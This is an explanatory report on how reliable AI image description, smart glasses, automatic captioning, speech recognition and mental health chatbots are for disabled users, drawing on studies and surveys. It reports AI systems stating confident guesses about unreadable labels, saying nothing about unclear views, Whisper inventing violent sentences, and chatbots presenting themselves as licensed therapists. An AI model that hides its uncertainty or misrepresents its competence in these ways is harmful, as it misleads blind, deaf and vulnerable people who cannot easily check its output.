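Packaged products are a good test of how photo quality affects AI descriptions, because a researcher can establish what is in the packet. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, collected 1,859 product photos from VizWiz, a long-running research project in which blind people sent in photos they had taken and questions about them. Of these, 729 were clear and 1,130 had at least one fault, such as blur, bad framing or rotation.

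The researchers asked four models to identify each product, then checked all 7,436 captions by hand. A caption counted as correct only if it gave the product, brand and variety, so "a can of beans" was wrong for a can labeled kidney beans. The table shows the share of products each model identified correctly.

| Model | Clear photos | Photos with any fault | Photos with several faults |
|---|---|---|---|
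| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 74.9% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 71.7% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

A company that advertised the 98.5% figure would mislead customers whose photos are often blurred, even though the figure is true and blind people took every photo.

Blur in a photo destroys small lettering first, so a model may still recognise a large brand name but miss the flavour or the ingredient. Shown a blurred box of Chewy Lemonhead & Friends sweets, Llama reported only "Lemon Head" candy. Bad framing leaves part of the product out of the photo, and the model has to guess the rest. GPT-4.1 and Gemini correctly identified Tide Pods from "Tid" and "DS", but none of the four models could identify a partly visible can of Sprite Zero. Such guesses are often right for famous brands, which is part of the problem, because the user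 hears right and wrong guesses in the same tone.

A rotated photo still contains all the words, but the smaller ones are harder for a model to read. GPT-4.1 was right on 89% of photos whose only fault was rotation, compared with 84% for bad framing and 78% for blur. Molmo was right on only 35% of the rotated photos. A sighted person would turn the packet round, but a blind person may not know which way up it goes.

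Garg and colleagues also report these effects as changes in odds, which can sound more dramatic than they are. In their statistical model of GPT-4.1, blur alone cuts the odds of a correct identification by about 94%, from roughly 61 to 1 to a little under 4 to 1. At those odds, GPT-4.1 still identifies about 79% of the products, but users who depend on it will see its failure rate rise from under 2% to about 21%.

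These results could overstate the models' accuracy. The researchers kept only photos that people could still identify, and most of the products were American brands, which the models probably recognize well. VizWiz photos are also public, so some may have been in the models' training data. On the other hand, many of the failed captions were incomplete rather than false, and newer phone cameras may take fewer blurred pictures. The results don't show how often a particular person gets a wrong description, because that depends on how many of their photos are flawed.

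Medicine packaging seems especially difficult. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier analysis which found that only 46% of 265 photos of medicine packaging from the same collection were legible. Even a better model can do little with the rest except indicate that they are illegible.

### Braille, other languages and questions without an answer

*Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025), a University of Copenhagen study, reports that 87% of questionnaire respondents used AI for visual help or would do so, and that many struggled to verify what it told them. The study then tested models on a wider range of tasks, with five tests covering captions for photos, questions about photos, Braille, objects in videos and questions about videos. The models were all fairly small, so they could respond quickly without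 expensive hardware.

Most of the models almost completely failed to read Braille. The researchers showed eight models pictures of English sentences in Braille and scored the transcriptions from 0 to 100 by how closely they matched the original. Qwen2-VL averaged 73.8, and none of the others got above 10. It looks like developers could fix this with training. When the team trained Llama 3.2, one of the models that had failed, on images of Braille, its transcriptions became roughly as good as Qwen2-VL's or better.

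Accuracy also dropped sharply outside English. The team translated 500 questions that blind people had asked about their photos into 34 languages. PaliGemma, the best model in English, fell from 75.6% to 16.9%, and MiniCPM-V 2.6 fell from 72.2% to 30.7%. Both had been trained on VizWiz questions, which probably inflated their English scores. Some of the drop came from both models often answering in English when asked in another language, but an English answer still doesn't help a blind person who speaks only Greek. The best model in the other languages, Qwen2-VL, averaged 44.9%, and accuracy was about as low in widely spoken languages as in rare ones.

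Questions that the footage can't answer are perhaps the most important test for users who can't see it. In one example, the user asks what a parcel says, but the video doesn't show enough to tell. The model should have said so, but it answered "Amazon". Karamolegkou and colleagues list hallucination among the models' remaining limitations.

A blind person may ask about a label that is out of view because they don't know what the camera has captured, whereas a sighted person can see that the label is missing and seldom needs to ask. Larger commercial models may well do better, but VisionPal's confident answers about unreadable text suggest that GPT-4o had a similar fault.

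### How blind people check, and what it costs them

Blind people have several ways to check an answer, but each misses certain errors. Touch and smell can reveal that a supposed box is a can, or that fruit has gone soft, but they can't distinguish two cans of the same size. In a March 2025 survey by Garg and colleagues, one respondent said an app identified canned pears as canned peaches, to which her husband is severely allergic. The app's most ridiculous mistakes, such as calling green beans spark plugs, are much less dangerous because anyone holding the can will know something is wrong.

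Taking another photo helps if the first was blurred or badly framed, but the user has to know what to change. Of the 86 survey respondents, only six were very or extremely confident that they understood why an app had rejected a photo. Seeing AI beeps to help people find a product's barcode. Of the respondents who described using this feature, 27 had negative or mixed experiences and 14 liked it. One person called it "a game of hot and cold". Some respondents had other disabilities that made it hard to hold the camera still.

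A second opinion from another app may be less independent than it seems. When Garg and colleagues chose their models, Seeing AI, Be My AI and ChatGPT all used GPT-4-class models from OpenAI. Apps built on similar models could easily misread the same label in the same way, and their agreement would then make the user more confident in a wrong answer. Comparing models from different companies should work better, and researchers have tried presenting several descriptions together.

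Asking a sighted person is usually the most reliable check, but it means waiting for someone to be free and letting them see what is in the photo. When personal privacy mattered most, 56% of respondents said they would mostly or almost always use only AI, often because they found it embarrassing to discuss private matters with a stranger. When safety mattered most, 53% leaned towards human help. A pregnancy test or a prescription can raise both concerns.

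Nearly half of the respondents said they needed two to four minutes to get the information they wanted about a product, and a fifth needed five to nine. Most took two or three photos. A sighted shopper can get the same information at a glance. Given the time this already takes, it isn't surprising that more than half said they checked a product description with a sighted person rarely or less often.

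Garg and colleagues summarise the best direct evidence on whether people notice errors, an earlier experiment in which blind participants used a prototype object recogniser on common foods such as crisps, fizzy drinks and canned goods. Participants identified only about half of the recogniser's errors, even after several attempts, possibly because many of the items had similar shapes and sizes.

If VisionPal's users had also caught half of the 122 false answers, they would have wrongly accepted 61 of the 468 answers, or about one in eight. This is only a rough guess because the two studies used different tools and tasks. The share is probably lower for objects that people can feel and higher for doses and cooking times, where a wrong number sounds as plausible as the right one.

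People may also catch errors late. One respondent realised that an app had misidentified a medicine only when the prescription seemed to be taking far too long to finish, and phoned the pharmacy. Others had switched to purpose-built systems such as ScripTalk, which reads a radio tag on the medicine container instead of a photo. This only works if the pharmacy has attached a tag.

### Live video and smart glasses

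Many of the problems with photos come from having to aim a phone at something and wait. Smart glasses free the user's hands, and live video lets a model track what is happening. In the March 2025 survey, 29% of respondents already used Ray-Ban Meta glasses to identify products. But live assistance is harder because the model has to get right when to speak as well as what to say.

*VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 761 videos. Blind and low-vision people filmed 530 of them, which made up about 94% of the footage, and the researchers staged the rest. GPT-5, the strongest model overall, scored 62.9 out of 100 for answering questions about the videos, 51.7 for guiding someone through a task step by step, and 21.9 for warning the user, without a prompt, about steps, obstacles and other things ahead. On pedestrian traffic lights, GPT-5 scored 8.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro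 scored 28.7.

The warning score combines whether the model spoke at the right time with whether its message was right, and GPT-5 graded the answers to questions, including its own, so these scores are not simple percentages of correct responses. The researchers also had to feed GPT-5 the video one frame at a time, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Even so, a model that scores 21.9 is far too unreliable for anyone to depend on, and OpenAI's newer models would need to be much better to change that conclusion.

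A missed warning is harder to notice than a wrong answer. A user can doubt what an app says a label reads, but if the app fails to mention a kerb, the user hears nothing, just as they would if the path were clear. A white cane or guide dog can still detect the kerb, so the danger depends on whether the person has come to rely on the app instead.

Some failures arose because the models responded as if the user could see. When someone wanted help finding an object, the response might be "pick it up", with no explanation of where it was. In *Sighted by Default* (2025), a study of real-time assistance, one participant complained that AI filled in whatever was unclear and "doesn't even tell me it can't see clearly". Three of the seven participants who had used AI assistants also found them too slow for changing situations. For example, a correct description of a crossing can be out of date if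 the lights change before the user hears it.

The camera is another weak point. In *Evaluating OCR Performance for Assistive Technology*, Feng, Ballem and colleagues (2026) had a volunteer walk towards a board of signs at different speeds, then ran text-recognition software on video from an iPhone and first-generation Ray-Ban Meta glasses. The phone's main camera gave the most accurate readings, and accuracy fell as the volunteer walked faster. The glasses have a wide-angle camera with a lower resolution, so distant letters take up very few pixels. The volunteer was sighted and the software wasn't Meta's, so the result is little evidence of how well Meta AI reads a sign. But it suggests that even a better model would get poorer pictures from the glasses than from a phone.

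People have done better in calmer conditions. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a trial of LifeInsight, a system that answers blind people's questions about what is around them. Thirteen blind and low-vision participants each worked through six scripted scenarios, and 63 of the 78 attempts (81%) succeeded. Scripted scenarios are easier than a busy street. A failure rate of about one in five would still be too high for crossing a road, though it might be acceptable for finding something in a kitchen.

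Evidence on newer smart glasses is mostly informal. A Consumer Reports reviewer with a little usable vision travelled with Ray-Ban Meta glasses and found them "a mixed bag". The Carroll Center for the Blind's *Meta Glasses FAQ* says the glasses now "seem to hallucinate less". The centre trains blind people to use them, so its impression deserves some weight, but the FAQ gives no error rate.

Research on navigation aids has a similar gap. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 108 studies and found that few had involved blind or low-vision participants. It also points out that constant spoken alerts can make navigation worse, because blind pedestrians listen to traffic and echoes to work out where they are. A device that warned about everything might therefore miss fewer hazards but leave its user less safe.

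### What Be My Eyes and Meta tell their users

Be My Eyes, the company behind Be My AI, tells people on its support page *Using Be My AI* not to use the tool for "scanning medicines, reading dosages, or other safety issues". Its *Terms of Service* extend the warning to ingredients that could cause an allergic reaction. This advice is sound given VisionPal's record on text, and much more candid than accessiBe's promises about its overlay.

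In the survey by Garg and colleagues, more than 45% of respondents said they would mostly or almost always rely on AI to read a medication label, and 37% said the same about allergens. VisionPal's participants had explicit instructions not to base critical decisions only on the app's answers, but some still asked it to identify medicines and confirm doses. They may have checked the answers elsewhere. But a warning does not give people another way to read a label, and someone who lives alone may decide that an unreliable reading is better than none.

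Be My Eyes also advises against using Be My AI for sensitive personal or financial information and recommends asking a trusted friend or relative instead. This keeps users from giving private data to an AI company, but it doesn't help those who turned to AI mainly so that friends wouldn't see their bank statements.

Meta's position is harder to interpret. Meta (2025) announced an accessibility setting in May that makes the AI in its Ray-Ban glasses give more detailed answers about what is in front of the wearer. On a product page, Meta says that blind people can ask its glasses to read text and describe their surroundings. Meta's *How to use detailed responses on AI glasses* warns that responses "may include inaccuracies" and tells people not to use them as a mobility aid. The results on unprompted warnings support that advice. But a blind person wearing the glasses in the street will find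 it hard to ignore a description of what is ahead when deciding where to walk.

The warning "may include inaccuracies" is true of a tool that is wrong once in a thousand answers and of one that is wrong once in four, but a user should treat the two very differently. The warnings about medicines and allergens are more useful because they name the tasks to avoid. But someone who asks an app what is in a can may be thinking only about dessert, and may not realize that a family member's allergy makes the answer a safety matter.

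## How well do automatic captions and speech recognition work for disabled people?

Speech recognition software turns speech into text, which deaf and hard-of-hearing people read as captions. People who find typing difficult use the software to dictate messages or control a phone. The best systems make few mistakes when one person with typical speech speaks clearly, but many more in medical appointments, in fast group conversations, and with people who have speech disabilities.

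### What word error rate measures

Developers usually report accuracy as a word error rate. They compare the software's text with a correct transcript and count the words it replaced, dropped or added:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words actually spoken

Suppose a doctor tells a deaf patient, "Take one tablet in the morning with food, and do not take it with your blood thinner, even at bedtime." If the caption drops "not", it misses one of 20 words, which is a word error rate of 5%. A company could call this caption 95% accurate, but a patient who followed it would combine two drugs that the doctor said to keep apart.

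If the caption begins "Take one tablets in morning with the food" and gets everything else right, it has one substitution, one deletion and one insertion. Its error rate is 15%, but the patient can follow it safely.

The caption with the harmless error even looks worse, because the one missing "not" is still grammatical. If the doctor speaks 1,000 words during the appointment, a 5% error rate means about 50 errors. Most will be trivial, but the patient can't tell which ones are serious.

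In real systems, too, the transcript with the lower error rate can be the one that loses the meaning. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) gives two systems' transcripts of "how do you spell exercise". One system produced "how do you feel exercise", which has an error rate of 20%. The other produced "how to spell exercise", which keeps the meaning but has an error rate of 40%.

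### Advertised accuracy and independent tests

AI-Media, a large captioning company, says its automatic captioner, Lexi, consistently delivers over 98% accuracy. *Fit for What Purpose?* (Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen, 2025) tested this claim with the NER score, which regulators and broadcasters in several countries use. Evaluators start with the number of words and deduct 1 point for each error that is misleading but believable, 0.5 for each that causes confusion and 0.25 for each that doesn't affect comprehension. They then divide the result by the number of words. The pass mark is 98%, so a 1,000-word passage could pass with 80 missing commas or with 20 misleading but believable errors.

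Lexi averaged 98.56% accuracy in English on clips that included school lessons, talks and interviews, so AI-Media's claim held up. About 89% of the errors were minor, and most involved punctuation. But a podcast with several celebrities scored only 97.37%, and Lexi often failed to identify who was speaking. A deaf person in a lively work meeting would probably have the same problems. Human captioners did slightly better in an earlier study of English-language captions, with averages mostly between 98.9% and 99.4%.

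Results on American live television were worse. In *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026) showed clips to 216 regular caption users, most of them deaf or hard of hearing. They compared the captions originally broadcast, probably written mostly by people, with automatic captions from AppTek, a supplier to US broadcasters. The automatic captions had a word error rate of 17.2%, about half the broadcast captions' 33.8%. But only 4 of the 70 automatic transcripts reached the 98% NER pass mark, compared with 11 of the 70 broadcast ones.

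When the researchers removed all delays, viewers rated automatic and broadcast captions almost equally, at 5.20 and 5.09 out of 7. A broadcaster that advertised the halved error rate would be right about word accuracy but would mislead viewers about how much better the captions were. With typical delays, about two seconds for automatic captions and eight for broadcast ones, the ratings fell to 4.81 and 3.66. Automatic captions can be the better choice for live television because they arrive sooner.

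Viewers based these ratings on their own sense of how well they understood and took no comprehension test, so plausible errors may not have lowered the scores. Participants were unusually well educated, and 87% described their English as highly proficient. Captions may work less well for deaf people whose first language is a sign language and who read English less easily.

Companies' own tests on lectures can be very small. Caption.Ed, which sells captioning software, advertises a 3% word error rate from a test on two recordings. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* tested 11 services on 120 recordings, 90 of them from university lectures. According to Thompson and colleagues, the researchers found that accuracy differed between real conditions and controlled tests, especially for live streaming. A live system has to display words before it receives the rest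 of the sentence.

The gap between accuracy and trust is more worrying in clinics. In *Assessing the Role of Medical Caption Technology to Support Physician-Patient Communication*, Hughes, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 10 deaf and hard-of-hearing adults talk to mock doctors wearing masks about back pain, headaches and high blood pressure. An app built on Google's speech recognition displayed captions on an iPad. Its word error rate, measured against professional human captioners' transcripts, ranged from 12.7% to 22.8%, or from about one word in eight to nearly one in four. Participants still said they completely or somewhat trusted the captions in 26 of 29 appointments.

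Their trust may have been reasonable, since the alternative was to lip-read someone wearing a mask, and several participants said the captions made them less anxious. But the researchers did not count how many errors involved a drug, dose or diagnosis, so we don't know how many were dangerous. There is some reason for concern, because *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, found that in psychiatric settings the software missed about one in five terms related to depression and made even more errors in statements about self-harm.

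A person can also correct automatic captions as they appear. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) tested this with people who were not professional captioners. Their corrections could make the captions accurate enough for deaf and hard-of-hearing users to rate them as understandable. This might suit a classroom or meeting with no professional captioner, though a patient may not want an extra person listening to a medical appointment.

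### What caption users told the American Foundation for the Blind

In 2025, the American Foundation for the Blind surveyed 1,735 US adults about AI, including 1,070 with disabilities. A working group from 19 disability organisations helped shape the questions. In their August report, *Innovation for Access*, Hanuschock and Silverman (2026) analysed the answers on assistive technology. They counted 842 users of AI captions, including 54 who were deaf or hard of hearing.

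Only 4% of caption users called AI captions extremely accurate, while 53% called them mostly accurate and 42% somewhat accurate. Most (64%) said human captions were better, 14% preferred AI captions, and the rest thought they were equally good.

Thirteen of the 54 deaf and hard-of-hearing users (24%) said an AI caption error had harmed them, compared with 57 of 473 hearing people with other disabilities (12%, although the report prints 15%) and 4% of nondisabled caption users. A similar share of blind and low-vision users (21%) said an error in an AI image description had harmed them.

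One participant wrote, "One skipped word almost killed my dog." Another saw the wrong date for their citizenship ceremony, and a third read captions that falsely showed a coworker using a racial slur.

The 24% figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only 54 deaf and hard-of-hearing users. It also leaves out errors that people never discovered. It doesn't show how often captions fail, because someone who uses them every day has many more chances to encounter a harmful error than someone who uses them once a month.

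### Speech that recognisers handle badly

Dysarthria is a motor speech disorder that can make speech slurred, slow or imprecise. Its causes include cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease, stroke and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services in September 2025 on recordings of eight people with dysarthria. The table gives word error rates for five of the services.

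| Service | Mild dysarthria | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI | 1.7% | 18.2% | 51.8% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1.6% | 17.7% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 17.9% | 60.1% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 2.8% | 21.8% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.3% | 22.5% | 65.7% |

Error rates for typical speech are commonly below 5%, so people with mild dysarthria got roughly the same service as everyone else. People with severe dysarthria, who may need speech recognition most, could not rely on any of the services. A company that tested only mild cases could therefore truthfully say that its product works for people with dysarthria.

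The study included only two people with mild dysarthria and four with severe. Average error rates for speakers in the severe group ranged from 49% to 78%, so a severity label alone is a poor guide to whether a product will work for a particular person. The recordings came from a public collection made with head-mounted microphones, so the services may perform worse in everyday use if they were trained on that collection or if users hold a phone at arm's length.

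More training data improves speech recognition considerably. The Speech Accessibility Project collects recordings from people with speech disabilities and shares them with developers. For its 2025 challenge, it supplied about 415 hours of speech from 524 people. The largest comparable public English collection between 2008 and 2023 had 22 hours from 16 people.

The organisers tested valid entries from 22 teams on people whose voices were not in the training data. Whisper large-v2, the best freely available model the organisers tried without extra training, had an error rate of 17.82%. The newer Whisper large-v3 did worse, at 22.81%. The winning team trained an Nvidia model on the project's recordings, and it had an error rate of 8.11%.

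But 8.11% does not describe disabled speakers in general. About three-quarters of the speech came from people with Parkinson's, and *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026) notes that most recordings were rated only minimally impaired in intelligibility. Zheng and colleagues did not report separate results for people with Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or stroke because the test included too few of them. Even the winning model's error rate varied widely between speakers.

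Aphasia is a language disorder, often caused by a stroke, that can make it hard to find words or form sentences. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared six services in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* and found error rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher for people with aphasia than for a control group. The average error rate was 11.7% for the mildest type of aphasia and 30.5% for the most severe. The researchers collected the transcripts in October 2023, so current services may do better.

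Stuttered speech can have more than one correct transcript. Someone who says "I w- want to, want to go" may want the software to write every sound or only "I want to go". Zheng and colleagues scored each recording against both kinds of transcript and kept the better result. In a small survey by Mei and colleagues, all six people with aphasia who answered the question preferred the tidied version. The choice of transcript can also change which product scores best. Whisper beat Amazon's service on nearly verbatim transcripts of people with aphasia, but Amazon's service did better when the researchers removed the repetitions.

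On its default setting, Microsoft's speech recognition stopped transcribing during the long pauses common in aphasia, so Mei and colleagues had to use another setting. Someone who stutters and gets stuck on a word for several seconds could have the same problem and may not know that another setting exists.

Deaf people's own speech gets less attention than the captions they read. Hughes and colleagues measured accuracy only on the mock doctors' words, although a doctor who relies on captions to follow a deaf patient could also be misled. One participant in the American Foundation for the Blind's survey said captions often failed to recognise their nearly deaf grandmother's speech, perhaps because of her age or accent. *EvolveCaptions* (2025) describes a system that adapts to each deaf or hard-of-hearing speaker during use, which Thompson and colleagues say can reduce errors. This seems promising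 for conversations with family and coworkers, but it won't help much in a first conversation with a stranger.

### How Whisper invented sentences

OpenAI promoted its speech recogniser, Whisper, as having near "human level robustness and accuracy", according to Fortune (2024). In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) found that Whisper sometimes added whole sentences that nobody had spoken. They ran 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia through Whisper in April and May 2023, and about 1.4% produced invented text. The rate was 1.7% for people with aphasia and 1.2% for those without.

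About 38% of the transcripts with invented text contained something the researchers considered harmful, such as violence, false health details or made-up relationships. When one person described a boy who was going to take an umbrella, Whisper added a passage about a "terror knife" and killing people. Other additions were more banal, such as "Thank you for watching!" after a sentence about Cinderella.

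Whisper writes text piece by piece, using both the sound and the words it has already produced. During a silence it has little sound to use, so it may continue with whatever text is likely to come next. This probably explains much of the difference between the groups, because silence or very faint speech made up 41% of the average recording from people with aphasia and 15% in the control group. The researchers found no similar invented text when they ran the problem recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI.

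A 1% rate can matter a lot when people use a tool often. By 2024 Nabla, a medical transcription tool built on Whisper, had processed more than 7 million doctor visits, according to Associated Press reporting cited by Mei and colleagues. We can't multiply the two figures to estimate the number of false medical notes, because Nabla used a different version of Whisper on different recordings. An average word error rate would hardly reveal invented sentences, and a doctor who reads a fluent one might attribute it to the patient.

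OpenAI had already reduced the problem by the time the study appeared. In December 2023, only 12 of the 187 recordings that had caused made-up text still did so, though nine of the 12 came from people with aphasia. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a modified version of Whisper, produced no harmful made-up text on the same set of recordings, but it got stuck repeating words on 10 of them until its developers added a filter.

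Later tests show that the weakness remained. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of clips containing no speech. This isn't comparable with the 1.4%, which came from recordings of people talking, but it suggests that a recogniser left running in a noisy room may invent text. The test comes from *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), which also compiled a list of Whisper's most common inventions so that software could remove them. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) instead changes the model itself so that it produces less text when nobody is speaking.

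GPT-4o had a related fault in Alsayegh and Masood's tests, where it sometimes responded to severely dysarthric English by writing in another language. Instructing it to transcribe the English verbatim reduced its error rate from 60.1% to about 53%, mainly by preventing these language switches. We can't tell from any of these results how often the newest recognisers invent text.

### When a device speaks for its user

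Some people who can't rely on their own speech use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) devices. They select letters, words or symbols, and the device speaks the result. The American Foundation for the Blind's survey included only 27 AAC users, so its results for them are only a first indication. Of these users, 30% rated their device's voice very good, 44% OK and 26% bad or very bad. About half said the voice represented them well, while 22% said it didn't represent them at all.

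In the survey, 82% of people who use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) devices said others always or mostly understood the device's voice. AI captions may not transcribe it as reliably. One participant called them "horrible" at transcribing some AAC devices, so a deaf person and an AAC user might each have a working tool and still be unable to talk to each other.

These ratings cover voices, not whether AI predicts the user's words correctly. Composing a message can be slow and tiring, so a device that completes sentences could be very useful. One user wanted better predictions based on context, and another wanted AI to turn complex ideas into accessible language.

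The danger is that the AI makes the user say something they didn't mean. Suppose someone in hospital enters "pain b", meaning "The pain is back", and the device offers "The pain is better". If the user selects it by mistake, the nurse hears a clear statement from the patient and has no reason to question it. This error misleads the listener, whereas a wrong caption or image description may mislead the user. The user may know the sentence is wrong but need a minute to correct it, and by then the nurse has left.

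The user may also accept a sentence only roughly right because writing the exact one takes too much effort. A developer who measures how much typing the device saves would count this as a success. An imprecise remark about dinner does little harm, but in a police interview or a decision about surgery, other people need to know which words the user chose.

### Sign-language gloves and avatars

Captions don't give deaf signers information in their own language, so automatic translation could help if it worked. In 2016, two University of Washington students won a prize for SignAloud, gloves that they presented as translating American Sign Language into speech. Deaf people and linguists objected that the gloves tracked only the hands. Signers also use their faces and bodies for grammar. Raised eyebrows can mark a question, and a headshake can make a sentence negative, so a translator that misses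 the headshake can reverse the meaning, just as a caption can by dropping "not".

Signing avatars work in the other direction, using an animated figure to translate text into sign language. In a 2018 statement, the World Federation of the Deaf and the World Association of Sign Language Interpreters accepted that avatars might be suitable for fixed, pre-recorded information, such as railway station announcements, but opposed using them to replace human interpreters. This distinction is sensible because a railway company can ask deaf signers to check a standard announcement before using it. When an avatar translates a doctor's words live, the patient sees only the avatar's version, and the doctor probably can't understand it.

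## Do mental health chatbots do what they are sold to do?

Some chatbots have eased adults' depression over a few weeks. The evidence that they ease anxiety is weaker, and there is very little evidence on teenagers. In tests, chatbots have often responded badly to people in crisis. The same chatbot can help most of its users a little and still fail the few who are in danger.

### Scripted apps, language-model apps and general chatbots

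A scripted therapy app, such as the original Woebot, sorts each user message into a category and sends back a reply a person wrote in advance. The replies are usually based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people change unhelpful patterns of thinking and behaviour. The app can send only replies its writers approved, but it may respond clumsily to messages they didn't foresee.

An app built on a language model writes a new reply each time. Its developers may train the model on examples of good therapy or give a general model detailed instructions. The conversation feels more natural, but usually nobody checks a reply before the user reads it.

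Many people use neither and talk to a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, or to a "therapist" character on a companion service such as Character.AI. The Stanford policy brief *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* cites a survey in which 24% of 2,000 US adults had used language models for mental health purposes. The brief also gives examples of chatbots whose names present them as professionals, including "Licensed trauma therapist" on Character.AI and "CounselorGPT - AI Therapist and Psychologist" on ChatGPT.

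Companies' claims for these chatbots vary widely. *AI-Enabled Psychotherapy Chatbots* (2026), an article in the consumer health newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, found chatbots advertised as a "free personal AI therapist" and as "clinical-grade mental health support". As of early February 2026, the FDA had not approved any AI psychotherapy chatbot. The maker of Wysa, a popular app, more modestly calls it an evidence-based self-help tool. OpenAI doesn't market ChatGPT as a therapist, but it promised "stronger built-in safety protections" when it launched a version for teenagers. Even a good trial of symptom relief can't establish whether a chatbot is safe, because safety depends on individual conversations, including rare ones that may never occur in the trial.

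### The Therabot trial

The strongest evidence for an app built on a language model comes from a trial of Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College developed. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) recruited 210 US adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Participants had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot, with daily prompts to use it for four weeks, and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

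The National Elf Service's commentary on the trial, *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, gives the results for depression. The researchers measured depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, with higher scores meaning worse symptoms.

| Average fall in depression score | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 6.13 | 7.93 |
| Waiting list | 2.63 | 4.22 |
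| Difference | 3.50 | 3.71 |

Researchers usually consider a five-point drop meaningful for a patient, and Therabot users' scores fell by more than that on average. But people on the waiting list also improved, so we can attribute only about 3.5 points of the drop to Therabot.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reported that people with depression who used Therabot had "a 51% average reduction in symptoms". The figure is accurate, but readers could easily assume that Therabot caused the whole reduction. By the eighth week, people without Therabot had improved a little more than half as much as those who had it.

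Researchers compare results from different questionnaires using an effect size called Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two groups by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Therabot's effect on anxiety was 0.84 after four weeks and 0.79 after eight. Its effect on worries about weight was 0.82 and then 0.63, though the true eight-week effect could be anywhere from 0.07 to 1.18.

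These results are impressive for a chatbot, and only seven people dropped out. But the participants had answered an advertisement for an AI study, about 60% had a degree, and around 27% were also receiving other treatment.

The trial also tested Therabot only with staff monitoring it, so the results don't show how the chatbot would perform if a company sold it without them. Staff read Therabot's replies after they were sent, and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff intervened only about once per 1,000 messages, but about once for every four people who used Therabot.

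### What a waiting list can and cannot show

People tend to join a trial when they feel especially bad, and many would feel better a month later without any help. A waitlist control group measures this improvement. If the chatbot group improves more, as it did in the Therabot trial, having the chatbot was probably better than waiting.

A waitlist control can't show which part of the experience helped. Therabot's users got daily prompts, a reason to reflect on their feelings and the expectation of getting better. They knew they were receiving treatment and rated their own symptoms, so that expectation alone may have improved their scores. The waiting list may also have made Therabot look better than it was, because people promised treatment later may put off looking for help elsewhere.

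For a person facing a year's wait for a therapist, it is useful to know that a chatbot is better than waiting. But that result doesn't support a claim that the chatbot matches a therapist, or even that it beats a free general chatbot.

Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, tested that last claim. They assigned 147 adults to the therapy app ChatMind, to ordinary ChatGPT running GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. After three weeks, both chatbots had reduced PHQ-9 depression scores compared with no chatbot, with effect sizes of 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. Neither had a significant effect on anxiety, and ChatMind did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any outcome.

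The trial was too small to rule out a modest advantage for ChatMind, and only 39% of ChatMind users completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of ChatGPT users. The trial also excluded people in psychiatric treatment. Still, a company that says its clinical design makes its app more effective than ChatGPT needs a comparison like this one, with more participants.

*AI Mental Health Apps*, a 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates technology for families, cites a comparison between a purpose-built AI chatbot and ELIZA, a decades-old program that doesn't use modern AI. Users of ELIZA improved more than users of the chatbot.

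### What the trials show together

Other trials mostly support a modest benefit for depression. In Woebot's first trial, college students who used the app for two weeks improved more than students who only received information. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* puts the effect on depression at about 0.44, with no significant difference in anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* combined ten studies with 1,301 participants and found an effect of 0.40 on depression. It found almost no effect on anxiety (0.03) across eight studies with 1,161 participants.

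An effect of 0.40 means that roughly 66% of chatbot users end up better off than the average person in the comparison group, compared with 50% if the chatbot did nothing. That is a useful benefit from a cheap tool that is available at night. But Therabot's effect on anxiety looks unusually large compared with the combined result, and other researchers need to replicate it before anyone advertises it.

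We also know little about how long the benefits last. Common Sense Media describes a 2025 analysis of 15 trials in which most treatments lasted eight weeks or less and only five trials reported any follow-up.

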